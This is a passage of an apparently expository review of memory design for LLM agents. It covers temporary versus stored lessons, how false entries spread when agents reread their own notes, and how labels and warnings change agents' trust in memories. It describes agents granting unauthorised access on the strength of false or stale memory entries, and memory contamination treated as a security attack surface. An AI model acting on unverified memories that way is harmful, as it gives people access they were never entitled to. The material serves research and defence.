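Their proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the record of every attempt but no rules. For each new task, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It finds up to ten similar tasks in a list of past results.
2. It uses those results to choose one of four modes: reading past attempts as they are, extracting useful actions from successes, writing a plan based on successes, or writing warnings based on failures.
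3. It retrieves up to five past attempts that suit the chosen mode. For warnings, it retrieves failures and, if possible, one success for contrast.
4. A model writes guidance for this task, unless the agent is reading the attempts as they are.
5. The agent carries out the task with the guidance in its context.
6. It saves the attempt, the result and the mode, and deletes the guidance.

After an initial period in which it tries every mode, the agent normally chooses the mode *m* with the highest score:

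*U*(*m*) = *r*(*m*) + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *r*(*m*) is the mode's average reward on the similar tasks, weighted towards closer and more recent tasks. *N* is the number of similar tasks found, *n* is how many of them used the mode, and *c* sets how strongly the formula favours modes the agent has rarely tried. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if the mode needed an extra model call.

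In a made-up example from the paper, an agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Of ten similar tasks, two used warnings, with a weighted success rate of 0.85. With a penalty of 0.20 and *c* set to 0.5, warnings score 0.85 − 0.20 + 0.54 = 1.19. The next best mode, a plan, scores 0.84, so the model reads three failed attempts and writes three warnings: pick the object up before heating it, heat it before putting it on the table, and don't search the cupboards for a microwave that is in plain view. The agent then finishes in six steps and discards the warnings.

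#### Where it helps and where it doesn't

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science tasks), using three open models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for storing only past attempts, 49.0% for storing only rules, and 49.3% for storing both.

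Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions used Gemma. On ALFWorld, Reflexion scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence 97.3%. On ScienceWorld, storing both attempts and rules scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence 54.1%. Both gaps are small, and the second is well within the variation between runs.

In a narrower, more direct test of the main idea, the researchers let the agent write guidance as usual, then either deleted it or stored it for later tasks. Deleting it was better in all four settings, by 28 points for Llama on ALFWorld and 12 on WebShop, but by only 3 and 7 points for Qwen, the stronger model on these tasks. If the benefit keeps shrinking as models get stronger, the best models of late 2026 may gain little from deleting their guidance, but nobody has tested this.

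The reduction in model calls is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Anti-Persistence averaged the fewest calls, with 9.3 per task against 9.5 for storing only past attempts, but it needed the fewest in just one of the nine combinations.

It also can't fully prevent the agent from repeating errors, because temporary guidance still influences what the agent does, and the record of what it did remains in the store.

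### What stored lessons are good for

The strongest recent evidence for keeping lessons comes from robotics. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (November 2026), Yao, Zou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. The model had up to 15 training attempts at a task. After each attempt, it read what it had done and whether it had succeeded, then rewrote a file of lessons. They froze the file before testing the robot in new scenes.

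The success rate rose from 46.7% to 81.7% across 510 test scenes, and from 11.3% to 82.5% on high-precision tasks. Tokens used per success fell from 8.12 million to 2.76 million, not counting training. Weaker models also improved when they used lessons GPT-6 Astra had written.

This system rewrites its lessons after every attempt, a practice that did much harm in the ARC-AGI experiments. Several differences could explain why it worked here. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model than GPT-5.4. Each file covers a single task, so the model has no unrelated lessons to merge. The system also makes at most 15 attempts, whereas some of the memories that Zhang and colleagues studied were updated hundreds of times. One memory in their study, on ScienceWorld, kept improving until about step 20. Finally, Yao and colleagues had the model support its lessons with commands and results from earlier attempts, and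 told it to treat measured positions as evidence about one scene, not as instructions for the next.

Lessons can also apply to a wider range of tasks than raw records. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, April 2026) tested a coding agent with memories from other kinds of programming work. With GPT-5 mini, the agent averaged 52.3% on six benchmarks without memory, 53.4% with raw records of past attempts and 56.0% with general lessons. The useful lessons were mostly about method, such as inspecting a program's structure before changing it and testing the result. Raw records sometimes misled the agent with details that didn't apply. The gain is modest, but it suggests raw records work best when the new task closely resembles the old one.

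Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit in a side experiment with rules that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. With so few tasks, the small loss from incorrect rules could be chance, but the benefit of correct rules is hard to dismiss, and a developer who discards every rule gives it up.

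### Judging rules by their results

Developers can track how well stored rules work. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), each lesson has counters for how often the agent retrieved it and how often success or failure followed. The agent gives less weight to lessons that keep preceding failures and may eventually drop them. *When to Forget* (2026) also scores memories by the results that follow their retrieval.

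Such counts can't establish that a lesson caused the result. A useless lesson about easy orders can precede more successes than a good lesson about difficult ones. *Delivered, Not Used* (November 2026), a paper on evaluating memory, is stricter and credits a memory only if the agent acted on something it contained. A warning gets no credit merely because the failure it described never happened.

Learning from results requires a reliable way to judge them. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting stored examples that had repeatedly led to poor outputs. On a task involving network attacks, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged the outputs against known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

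#### Keeping evidence for and against each rule

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) gives each rule its own log of evidence. The agent predicts whether the prices of five large American stocks will rise or fall. Once the outcome is known, a model compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules and notes which rules helped or hurt, never replacing earlier notes. If a rule keeps failing, the system stops showing it to the agent but keeps the rule and its log, in case the conditions that suited it return.

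The agent learned from prices between 2013 and 2016 and made predictions for 2017. It was right 51.2% of the time with no rules and 46.3% with every rule it had written. Scoring and rewriting the rules brought its accuracy back to 51.1%, and the full review process raised it to 56.5%. The same experience helped or harmed the agent depending on how the system managed it. However, the test covers only five stocks in one year of a mostly rising market, and the comparison does not include a forecaster that always predicts a rise, which might have done well.

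Cui and colleagues point to similar evidence from SkillsBench, a test of written instructions for agents. Instructions that people had selected and checked raised success rates by 16.2 points, while instructions that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

#### Testing a rule before storing it

Waiting for results means letting the agent act on bad rules for a while. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, a November study, test each rule first. A model writes the proposed lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on 40 cases:

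- 8 cases where it should help
- 16 cases designed to expose it as too broad
- 16 cases that the agent already handles well

The system stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails in no more than 5% of the second group, and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. With 16 cases, a single failure exceeds the 5% limit. If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and retests it.

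In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped in the cases they were meant for but did harm in others. On average, those lessons failed in 23% of the cases designed to reveal their flaws. An agent that checked only whether a lesson helped with similar tasks would have stored all 101.

Overall, 3.6% of the stored lessons proved harmful, compared with 10.6% when Tang and colleagues left out the cases designed to expose broad rules. The harmful share ranged from 1.9% for school mathematics to 13.1% for questions about long conversations, so the overall figure may be too optimistic for a personal assistant. They used older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their method also requires tasks that software can check and dozens of trial runs per lesson, so it is hard to apply to events that an agent can't easily rerun, such as late deliveries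 to a purchasing agent.

### When to store a lesson

Before storing a lesson, the agent should be able to say what it did and how it knows this made a difference. The prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, sets three conditions for a lesson. The agent must have made an identifiable choice. Something it observed must link that choice to progress or to avoiding an error. And the lesson must still be useful without the names, values and answers of the original task. If the agent knows only that it failed, it stores nothing. The rule about late orders doesn't qualify either, because no observation links the supplier's move to the delays.

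The amount of evidence and the length of storage should depend on how widely the agent will apply the inference. These limits fit the results above, although the studies don't settle how long each kind of entry should last:

| Inference | When to store it | Evidence to keep with it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess about one event, such as why 14 orders were late | When someone plans to check it | The inputs, and a note that nothing supports it yet | Until the check, or until the question no longer matters |
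| A diagnosis of a failed attempt | When the agent will retry the same task | The task as stated, the action that failed and the exact response | Until the task succeeds or the agent gives up |
| A method that worked once | As an example, not a rule | The full record of the attempt and how someone verified the result | While similar tasks continue and the example keeps helping |
| A general rule | After it has helped in several separate cases and passed tests where it might do harm | Its conditions, with the cases for and against it | While results support it, with a new test whenever the model or tools change |

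A rule based on one success shouldn't sound as if it rests on many. But the prompt in *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), a paper on customer-service agents, tells the model not to soften a lesson with alternatives or conditions it hasn't verified, because "hedged rules do not survive the next conversation". Leaving out untested alternatives is reasonable, but the uncertainty then has to be recorded outside the rule. A separate field containing "worked in one case" keeps the instruction clear and shows how little evidence supports it.

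When new evidence arrives, the agent should write a new version of the rule from the evidence log, without the old version in its context. The ARC-AGI results suggest this is safer than editing the old text. The system can retire the old version but keep it with its evidence, so that a later agent proposing the same rule can find out why it failed. Attempts made under a rule should carry the rule's identifier, so that if the rule turns out to be wrong, a developer can exclude those attempts when the agent next looks for lessons.

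Suppose the purchasing agent later compares delivery times for six suppliers that moved, and finds that deliveries slowed after the move for four and stayed the same for two. It could then store: "If a supplier's orders are late and it has recently moved, compare delivery times before and after the move." The agent would list all six cases in the entry and note that it hasn't yet looked at suppliers that didn't move. The entry still wouldn't justify telling anyone that a move had caused a particular delay.

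## How false entries multiply when an agent rereads its own notes

Suppose a user asks the purchasing agent where a supplier is based. The agent searches its memory store, finds several notes that list Leeds, answers "Leeds" and saves the answer as a new entry. Later searches can return that entry too. If Leeds is wrong, the store has gained another false entry without any new evidence. Stored rules can spread through an agent's logs in a similar way, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. With simple facts, researchers can express this loop as a formula and measure it.

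Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied ignored proposals, did both in September in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented companies and gave each one a figure, such as 68.91 million for Baldrix Holdings, so that no model could have learned the answer in training. The memory store began with ten entries about one company, some with the right figure and the rest with a version that had one digit changed. The software never deleted an entry. At each of 150 steps, it picked eight entries at random, the model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store.

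### The copy function

A single curve, the copy function γ(φ), describes the model's part in this loop. It gives the probability that the agent writes a false value when a share φ of the retrieved entries is false. The researchers measured it by counting how often each model wrote a false value after seeing each number of false entries from zero to eight.

Gemma 3 27B, one of five small open models in the main tests, wrote false values far more often once seven of the eight entries were false. It did so in at most 5% of cases with up to five false entries, 10% with six, 93% with seven and 100% with eight.

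Let *n* be the number of entries in the store, *f* the share of them that are false, and *k* the number retrieved at each step. A store with false share *f* can produce various mixtures of eight entries. Averaging the copy function over those mixtures gives γ̄(*f*), the overall chance that the next entry is false. The store has *fn* false entries now, and one step adds γ̄(*f*) more on average, so the expected new share is

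*f*′ = (*fn* + γ̄(*f*)) / (*n* + 1)

and the expected change is

*f*′ − *f* = (γ̄(*f*) − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

The share of false entries therefore tends to rise when the next entry is more likely to be false than a typical stored entry, and to fall when it is less likely. Each new entry also changes this share less as the store grows.

If a large store of *n* entries contains one false entry, a search that returns *k* entries will include it with probability *k*/*n*, and the agent will then copy it with probability γ(1/*k*). To keep its share of 1/*n*, the false claim needs to gain 1/*n* of an entry per step on average, so it spreads if *k* × γ(1/*k*) is greater than 1. With eight retrieved entries, that means a copy rate above 1/8, or 12.5%. The copy rate was 5% or less for all five models.

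Likewise, when one of the eight entries in a store is true and the rest are false, the truth spreads only if the agent writes it more than 12.5% of the time. Gemma did so 7% of the time. With Gemma, rare truths and rare falsehoods therefore both tend to fade, which is why a store tends to end up either nearly all true or nearly all false.

### How a run tips

Most of the tests started with nine false entries out of ten. The table uses Gemma's measured copy rates to work out what happens next:

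| Entries in the store | Share already false | Chance that the next entry is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 9 are false | 90% | 94% |
| 11, after a false first answer | 91% | 95% |
| 11, after a true first answer | 82% | 51% |
| 12, after two true answers | 75% | 28% |

One true answer nearly halves the chance of another false one, because many retrievals now include two true entries, and Gemma rarely copies a false entry retrieved alongside two true ones. Chen and colleagues print two runs step by step, and in both, Gemma retrieved seven false entries and one true one at the first step. The store ended 7% false in the run where Gemma then wrote the true figure, and 99% false in the run where it wrote the false one.

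Chen and colleagues found that the direction of change after the first few steps predicted the outcome in 12 of 15 runs, and they regard this early timing as unexplained. The table suggests part of the explanation, at least for Gemma. Their formula doesn't show the effect because it treats the eight retrieved entries as independent draws, which is a poor approximation when the store has only ten entries.

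In a larger test with 44 companies, 173 of 220 runs ended with more than half of their entries false. Another 39 ended with no more than 31% false, and only 8 fell in between. The average final share of false entries was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of it. A developer who averages error rates over many agents could therefore get a figure that is close to the actual rate for very few of them.

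The researchers tested whether the copy function captures what matters about a model by replacing each model with its own curve in a simulation. Curves measured on 22 of the companies predicted the share of runs on the other 22 that would end mostly false, with an average error of about seven or eight percentage points. Curves measured on only three companies predicted poorly. Gemma's predicted that 9% of runs would end mostly false, but 68% did.

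Even the better curves don't explain why 10 of Gemma's 20 runs ended mostly false when only one entry in ten was false at the start. A model that copies a lone false entry 3% of the time should almost never end up with mostly false entries. The copying rate probably varies widely between topics, which the average doesn't show. In a related test on nine companies, all five models ended mostly false on the same four companies and mostly true on the other five.

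### How false a store can become

A store that never deletes anything keeps its original true entries, which limits the share of entries that can be false. If it starts with ten entries, nine of them false, and the agent adds 150 false answers, then 159 of its 160 entries are false, or 99.4%. The main tests used this setup, and some runs reached the limit.

Adding *R* verified entries to the agent's own 150 lowers the limit to 159/(160 + *R*). With 20 verified entries, the limit is 159/180, or 88.3%. Chen and colleagues did not test 20, but they tested other amounts from 5 to 148, and their formula covers this case. Adding the 20 entries raises the chance that a random retrieval of eight includes at least one true entry from 5% to 64%.

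The agent may therefore answer wrongly even though the right answer is still in its memory. On stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly 13 to 23% of the time after one retrieval. When the researchers repeated the retrieval eight times, the right answer came up at least once for 63 to 75% of the questions. Asking the same question several times, with different entries retrieved each time, is an easy way to find contradictions in a store.

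### Real facts and larger models

Invented companies are a hard case because the model can rely only on its notes. Chen and colleagues also tested two of the open models, Granite 4.1 8B and Ministral 8B, on 36 real facts from the database Wikidata. Each fact paired a place with its capital, and the false value was another real capital. When one entry in ten was false at the start, comparing the copy rate with 1/8 gave the right direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs.

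This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers measured the copy rate in the same runs whose direction they used it to predict. Also, only about 19 of the 360 runs ended with mostly false entries, so always predicting a fall would probably have worked nearly as well.

Of the runs that started 90% false, about 17% ended mostly false, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented companies. When all eight retrieved entries were false, the models always copied them for invented companies, but only 41% of the time for the capitals they had learned best in training and 71% for those they had learned least well. But an agent's memory mostly holds things like a supplier's address or a user's plans, which no model learns in training, so in this respect the invented companies are the better guide to how false entries spread there.

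Two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, did no better on invented companies. When 90% of the starting entries were false, Sonnet's notes ended mostly false in all 20 runs and GPT-4o's in 14 of 20. The pooled rate is 34 out of 40, or 0.850, as the results table shows. The paper's one-page summary lists 0.786, apparently copied by mistake from the result for the five open models (173 out of 220). Chen and colleagues had predicted a rate below one half. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were well behind the best models by late 2026, and nobody has repeated the test on newer ones.

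Sonnet's result doesn't necessarily mean it reasons badly. If nine notes give one figure, one gives another and there is no other evidence, believing the nine is sensible. The mistake is saving the answer as if it were independent evidence. Under He and Yu's proposed rule for independent support, answers derived from the same notes would add nothing to the count.

### Verify early

Adding one true entry to a store of *n* entries multiplies the share of false entries by *n*/(*n* + 1). This cuts the share by about 9% when the store has 10 entries, but by less than 1% when it has 150. The agent also has more steps in which to copy a true entry that was added early.

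Chen and colleagues added 15 verified entries per run and varied only when they arrived. Each row covers 15 runs:

| When the verified entries arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. Without verification, the same starting conditions gave 47% in this sample and 79% in the larger one. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a follow-up with 220 runs each, whether the researchers added 45, 75 or 120 verified entries.

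For the purchasing agent, this means checking a supplier's address when the agent first saves it to memory. By the time of an annual review, the agent may have repeated a wrong address in dozens of entries, and correcting one of them would change little.

### Checks that trust the majority

Checking each new entry for consistency before storing it, as many developers would do to stop the loop, can make the problem worse when most stored entries are already false. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version that stored an answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved entries. The check helped or made no difference in stores that started mostly true, but it rejected the corrections in stores that started mostly false. For three models in the mostly false stores, the final share of false entries averaged between 73% and 93% without the check and was 99.4% for all three with it.

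Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, report better results from a check published in July. A model scores each proposed fact five times, from 0 to 1, on how strongly the available context supports it. The software stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. In two tests based on real conversations, half of the proposed facts had one detail changed to make them false. With Qwen2.5-32B, false facts made up 34.1% of those stored in one test and 36.7% in the other.

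The two findings are compatible because, in both conversation tests, Zhang and Li had put the correct facts into memory beforehand, so whatever agreed with memory was usually true. Even so, in one test the check rejected 42% of the correct facts, often because the conversation had only implied them. On short invented texts that stated each fact plainly, it kept all the true facts and admitted almost no false ones.

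A consistency check should compare a new entry with the message or tool result it came from, which the evidence log preserves. If the check compares the entry with the agent's earlier conclusions instead, past mistakes can affect which entries are accepted. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related loop, in which an agent's own grades for its memories influence which ones it reuses.

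### Labels that say nothing about truth

Chen and colleagues expected that marking where each entry came from would help in stores where most entries were false, but it helped in only two of the five models. Marking cut the copy rate from 80% to 22% in one model and raised it from 31% to 58% in another. When the researchers scrambled the marks so that they carried no information, the stores ended up nearer the bad end of the range than the middle. Marks reliably lowered the share of false entries only when they correlated with whether the entries were true.

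In this loop, the agent's own answers are about as reliable as the entries it read, so knowing that the agent wrote an entry is little help in judging whether it is true. The labels in AuthMem-Bench worked because they marked permission, which a claim's origin directly determines. An origin label can help an agent judge truth if one kind of source is more reliable than another.

### Where the loop may behave differently

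Real memory systems rarely pick entries at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked entries by similarity to the question instead, the software kept returning the same eight. Compared with random selection, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for stores that started 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% for stores that started 90% false. Ranking reinforced whichever kind of entry, true or false, was more common early on. It couldn't favour true entries, because a question about a company's revenue is no more similar to the right figure than to the wrong one.

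Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent stores every answer it gives, and they don't estimate how often deployed agents behave like their simulation. A system that saves only what users and tools supply wouldn't create this loop, and one that merges duplicates wouldn't accumulate 150 copies of a claim.

#### Memories that replace old entries

Overwriting old entries can remove false ones from a store as well as true ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a store that keeps at most four past attempts per task, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure, and replaces them as better or newer ones arrive.

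Suppose that at each step a good entry goes bad with probability *p* and something replaces a bad entry with a good one with probability *q*. The bad share *e* settles where the two flows are equal, at (1 − *e*)*p* = *eq*, which gives

*e* = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If 2% of correct entries become false at each step and 8% of false ones are corrected, the store settles at 20% false entries, whatever share it started with. A store that only adds entries has no such equilibrium.

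Yang and colleagues didn't measure *p* or *q*, so they can't say what the share would be in practice. They call an entry "erroneous" if it gets credit for successes it did nothing to cause, so an erroneous entry is not necessarily false. In a test where 10% of the initial entries were noise, the noisy share fell to 0.15% after ten rounds, compared with 1.02% in a system that keeps every attempt.

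#### Memories that the agent rewrites

Some agents keep a single summary and rewrite it after every action. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two false claims in the summary of an agent playing a text game. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, when the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The game's next message gave both facts correctly, but when the agent rewrote its summary, it corrected the location and kept the false claim about the pot.

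The false claim about the pot then survived several more rewrites, although the game's output kept showing that the pot was empty. Eventually the wording became vague and the claim disappeared, but it was never marked as wrong in the summary. The location error came back after the agent had corrected it.

Choi and colleagues chose this episode after the fact, and their models had only two or three billion parameters, so the episode shows that such errors can happen but not how often. They also tried several ways of training the model that writes the summary. Teaching it to predict a label related to task progress raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, but they didn't measure whether the summaries contained fewer false claims.

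If a claim drops out of a summary without an explicit retraction, the agent has no record that the claim was found to be false, and nothing stops it from writing the claim again.

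## Presenting memories so that the agent weighs them correctly

When a search returns an entry, the software can show the model the sentence alone, attach a label such as "unverified", or add an instruction about how to use it. Tests of these options have given very different results. In the most detailed test, how confident an entry sounded influenced the models more than who had supposedly said it.

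### How a remark becomes a stored fact

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, June 2026) put an AI agent in charge of access requests. Each request required one of four clearance levels, which were, from lowest to highest, viewer, editor, admin, and owner. The agent could grant the request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't reliably determine the person's clearance. A fictional user, Alice, was a viewer, but the agent's memory listed her as an admin.

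Kwon first gave the false claim to three memory systems, in remarks such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Mem0 and LangMem stored it as a plain fact every time, without noting that a user had said it. One Mem0 entry read "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The third system saved each message word for word with its speaker and never turned the claim into an unattributed fact.

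Kwon calls these remarks hedged, but the five printed in the paper are casual and contain no "probably" or "I think". The rates of 100% and 0% therefore measure lost attribution, not lost doubt. The word-for-word store could hardly have lost the attribution, because its entries begin with "user:". A smaller test of Zep, with 12 names, gives better evidence about lost doubt. When the message said that someone was "probably an admin", Zep never stored this as a fact. When the message reported a rumour that someone had been promoted, Zep stored the promotion as a fact in 11 of 12 cases, though it also kept the original message.

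When the memory entries kept the user's exact words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted no unauthorised requests, but the other four models granted as many as they had with Mem0's entries.

### Confident wording and named sources

In the main experiment, Kwon bypassed the memory systems and put the false claim directly into the prompt, worded in seven ways. The table shows how often each model gave Alice access she should not have had.

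| What the memory said | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| A user states that it is | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The "system of record" says that it is | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
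| A user thinks that she is | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models granted every request that an admin could make and refused those that required an owner, so the repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test rather than how often agents make this mistake. When Kwon gave three of the models equal numbers of requests at each level, the rate was 67%, because they wrongly granted requests at two of the three levels above viewer. Comparing the rows is more informative. Naming a user as the source made a large difference only for Haiku, and naming an official system made none. Expressing doubt in the sentence reduced wrong grants for all five models.

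Some expressions of doubt did much less. "Alice is reportedly an admin" had the same effect as the flat claim on four of the five models. Kwon read the reasoning that three of them wrote before they decided. GPT-4o mini and Llama dropped "reportedly" in their reasoning and treated Alice as an admin. Sonnet wrote in 18 of 19 cases that the clearance was uncertain, then granted access anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon added to this part of the study, wrongly granted access in only 5% of hearsay cases.

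A general tendency to approve requests can't explain these results. When Alice was an admin but the memory flatly called her a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied her legitimate requests every time. Kwon also tested the seven wordings on an agent that approved spending from a budget. Naming a source still made no difference, and "probably" and "rumor has it" helped less than before.

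A named source may matter more when the model has other information to compare with the claim. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen, Llama and OLMo models claims that contradicted what they had learned in training. Changing a claim's stated authority changed whether the models followed the claim or what they had learned. Kwon's models had no other information about Alice to compare with the memory.

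### A true remark that goes out of date

Agents can make the same mistake when nobody has said anything false. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice had become an admin, then moved on to other subjects. Alice later became a viewer again. When the conversation included this change, Mem0 and LangMem updated their entries, and Sonnet 4.6 granted none of 16 unauthorised requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both systems still listed her as an admin. Sonnet then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0's entries and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

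Neither system could have recorded a change that nobody told it about. Kwon didn't include the word-for-word store in this test, so the test doesn't show that rewriting the remark caused the errors. But the rewritten entries made it hard to tell how old the information was. LangMem's entry dated the promotion to "last week", which means a different week depending on when an agent reads it. Mem0's entry gave a date for the promotion but not for the statement that Alice "is now handling deploys".

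### Passive tags and active instructions

Kwon tried two kinds of warning. One was a passive tag marking the information as unverified and from an earlier record. The other was an active instruction to the agent not to trust the information and to escalate any decision that depended on it.

With no warning, all five models made wrong grants in 77% of cases when the memory was false, and none escalated needlessly when it was right. The passive tag had these effects:

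| Model | Wrong grants when the memory was false | Needless escalations when the memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The models that responded most to the tag also doubted correct memories most often. They could not be more selective, because true and false memories had the same tag. The effect also varied between tests. On entries that Mem0 had written, the tag helped Sonnet least of the five models, reducing its wrong grants only from 72% to 52%. When the task was to keep a running total, the tag had no effect. The models added the unverified number to the rest, and every later total was wrong.

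The active instruction stopped all wrong grants, but the agents also escalated every request when the memory was correct. This happened because the instruction told them to escalate anything that depended on the memory, which was their only information about Alice's clearance. Even Qwen, which had ignored the tag, followed the instruction every time.

Kwon argues that the doubt should be part of the claim, because a tag beside a confident sentence is easy to ignore. The evidence for this is mixed. Like a tag, the wording "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" leaves the claim intact, yet wordings of this kind reduced wrong grants to 27% or less on the five main models. The rate was 39% on a larger Qwen model that Kwon added.

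Kwon also changed the prompt for writing memories, telling the model to keep any hedge from the user's message. For hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, while escalations rose from 35% to 70%. This worked better than the active instruction because the agents became more cautious only where the user had expressed doubt, and still acted on statements that users had made with confidence.

### Giving the agent a second source

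An agent that can't verify a memory may be right to escalate. Kwon therefore gave three models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B) a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, along with the false memory. All three decided every request correctly and escalated none. They also followed the directory when the memory was a plain statement with no warning attached, so the improvement came from adding the directory.

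This was easy in the test because the directory was always right, and the prompt described it as authoritative and instructed the agent to check the memory against it. A real directory may be out of date, or someone may have filled it in from the same mistaken message.

Kwon constructed all these scenarios, so they show how particular models handled particular cases, not how often deployed agents make mistakes. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and none of the models in the study is among the strongest of late 2026.

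### The Arcade.dev warning

A test at the software company Arcade.dev had a more encouraging result, but the published account is very short. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the abstract of a talk for an October 2026 conference, Argha reports that warnings reduced "one class of context contamination" from 88.8% to 33.3%. The server places a warning above stored text, telling the agent that another agent wrote the text and that it may be out of date. The abstract doesn't define contamination, name the models or give the number of trials. Argha acknowledges that the design leaves some kinds of attack unsolved.

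The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (August 2026) calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". That seems fair, since more than a third of the original contamination remained. It also says that a memory good enough to help write an explanation may not be good enough to justify changing a live system.

The rest of Argha's design depends less on the model's judgement. Each stored text has a footer recording who wrote it and when, and a fingerprint of the files it describes, taken when the agent wrote the text. Software can use the fingerprint to detect whether those files have since changed. In *The Runtime Envelope*, Argha proposes sending such information with every tool result, along with what the agent may access and what has changed recently.

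### Why labels did better in AuthMem-Bench

Kwon's tag was unreliable, but correct labels in AuthMem-Bench stopped most unauthorised actions. No experiment has compared the two designs, so the explanations here are interpretations.

The most convincing explanation for the different results is that AuthMem-Bench attached a rule to each label. Zhan and colleagues placed these rules directly above the memories, and the agent could use a memory to fill in missing details only as far as its label allowed. Kwon's tag described the memory but didn't tell the agent what to do with it. When Kwon did give an instruction, every model followed it, including those from 2024.

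The labels in AuthMem-Bench also varied between memories according to what the agent was allowed to do. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the most restrictive label, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but the agents also completed fewer authorised tasks. This resembles how Kwon's agents escalated everything. Labels for truth have the same limitation, since Chen and colleagues found that marks reliably reduced false entries only when the marks correlated with whether entries were true.

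Newer models probably helped too, but they can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.6 was a recent model when Kwon tested it, and GPT-5.4 mini still took 33% of unauthorised actions in AuthMem-Bench when given a bare claim with the correct label.

A very small model may weigh memories incorrectly even when given a rule for doing so. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (October 2026), Alpay and Alpay tested a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters. They labelled each record with its source and told the model to give priority to original statements. It answered 45 of 64 yes-or-no questions correctly. After they added five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record, it answered 32 correctly, no better than guessing. When software removed the summaries before the model saw them, the score was 45 again, because the prompt was then the same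 as before. The model often changed its answer when the two options swapped places, so these results are weak evidence about stronger agents.

Both tests gave agents an alternative to acting. Agents in AuthMem-Bench could ask the user a question, and Kwon's could escalate. The presence of an alternative therefore explains less than it might seem to. The difference may be that asking the user could produce the missing information, whereas escalating only passed the decision to someone else.

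### A format for showing memories

These results suggest putting the rules first and then the entries, with the source and any doubt in the sentence itself. Each entry should also say how to check it. If the purchasing agent later had to advise on renewing the supplier's contract, its context might contain this:

Notes from earlier sessions should carry a warning that they may be out of date, and each should be labelled as a record, a report or a guess. Suppose an agent saved three notes on 12 October 2026. The first is a record that the late-orders query returned 14 rows for orders due from 1 January to 30 September 2026. The agent may quote a record with its date, but should repeat the query before relying on the result today. The second is a report that the user said the supplier had moved to Leeds. It notes that the user did not say how they knew and that nobody has checked. The agent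 may use a report to decide what to ask or look up, but should confirm it before acting on it, in this case by asking the supplier. The third is a guess. The agent suspected that the move had caused the delays, but the note states that it has no source for this. The agent may suggest checking a guess, here by comparing delivery times before and after the move, but should not give it as a reason for a decision.

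Nobody has tested this exact format, so a developer should try it on the model that will read it. In Kwon's tests, naming the user had little effect, while "never verified" worked on all five models. The sentence about Leeds therefore states that nobody has checked the claim, and it avoids "reportedly" for the same reason.

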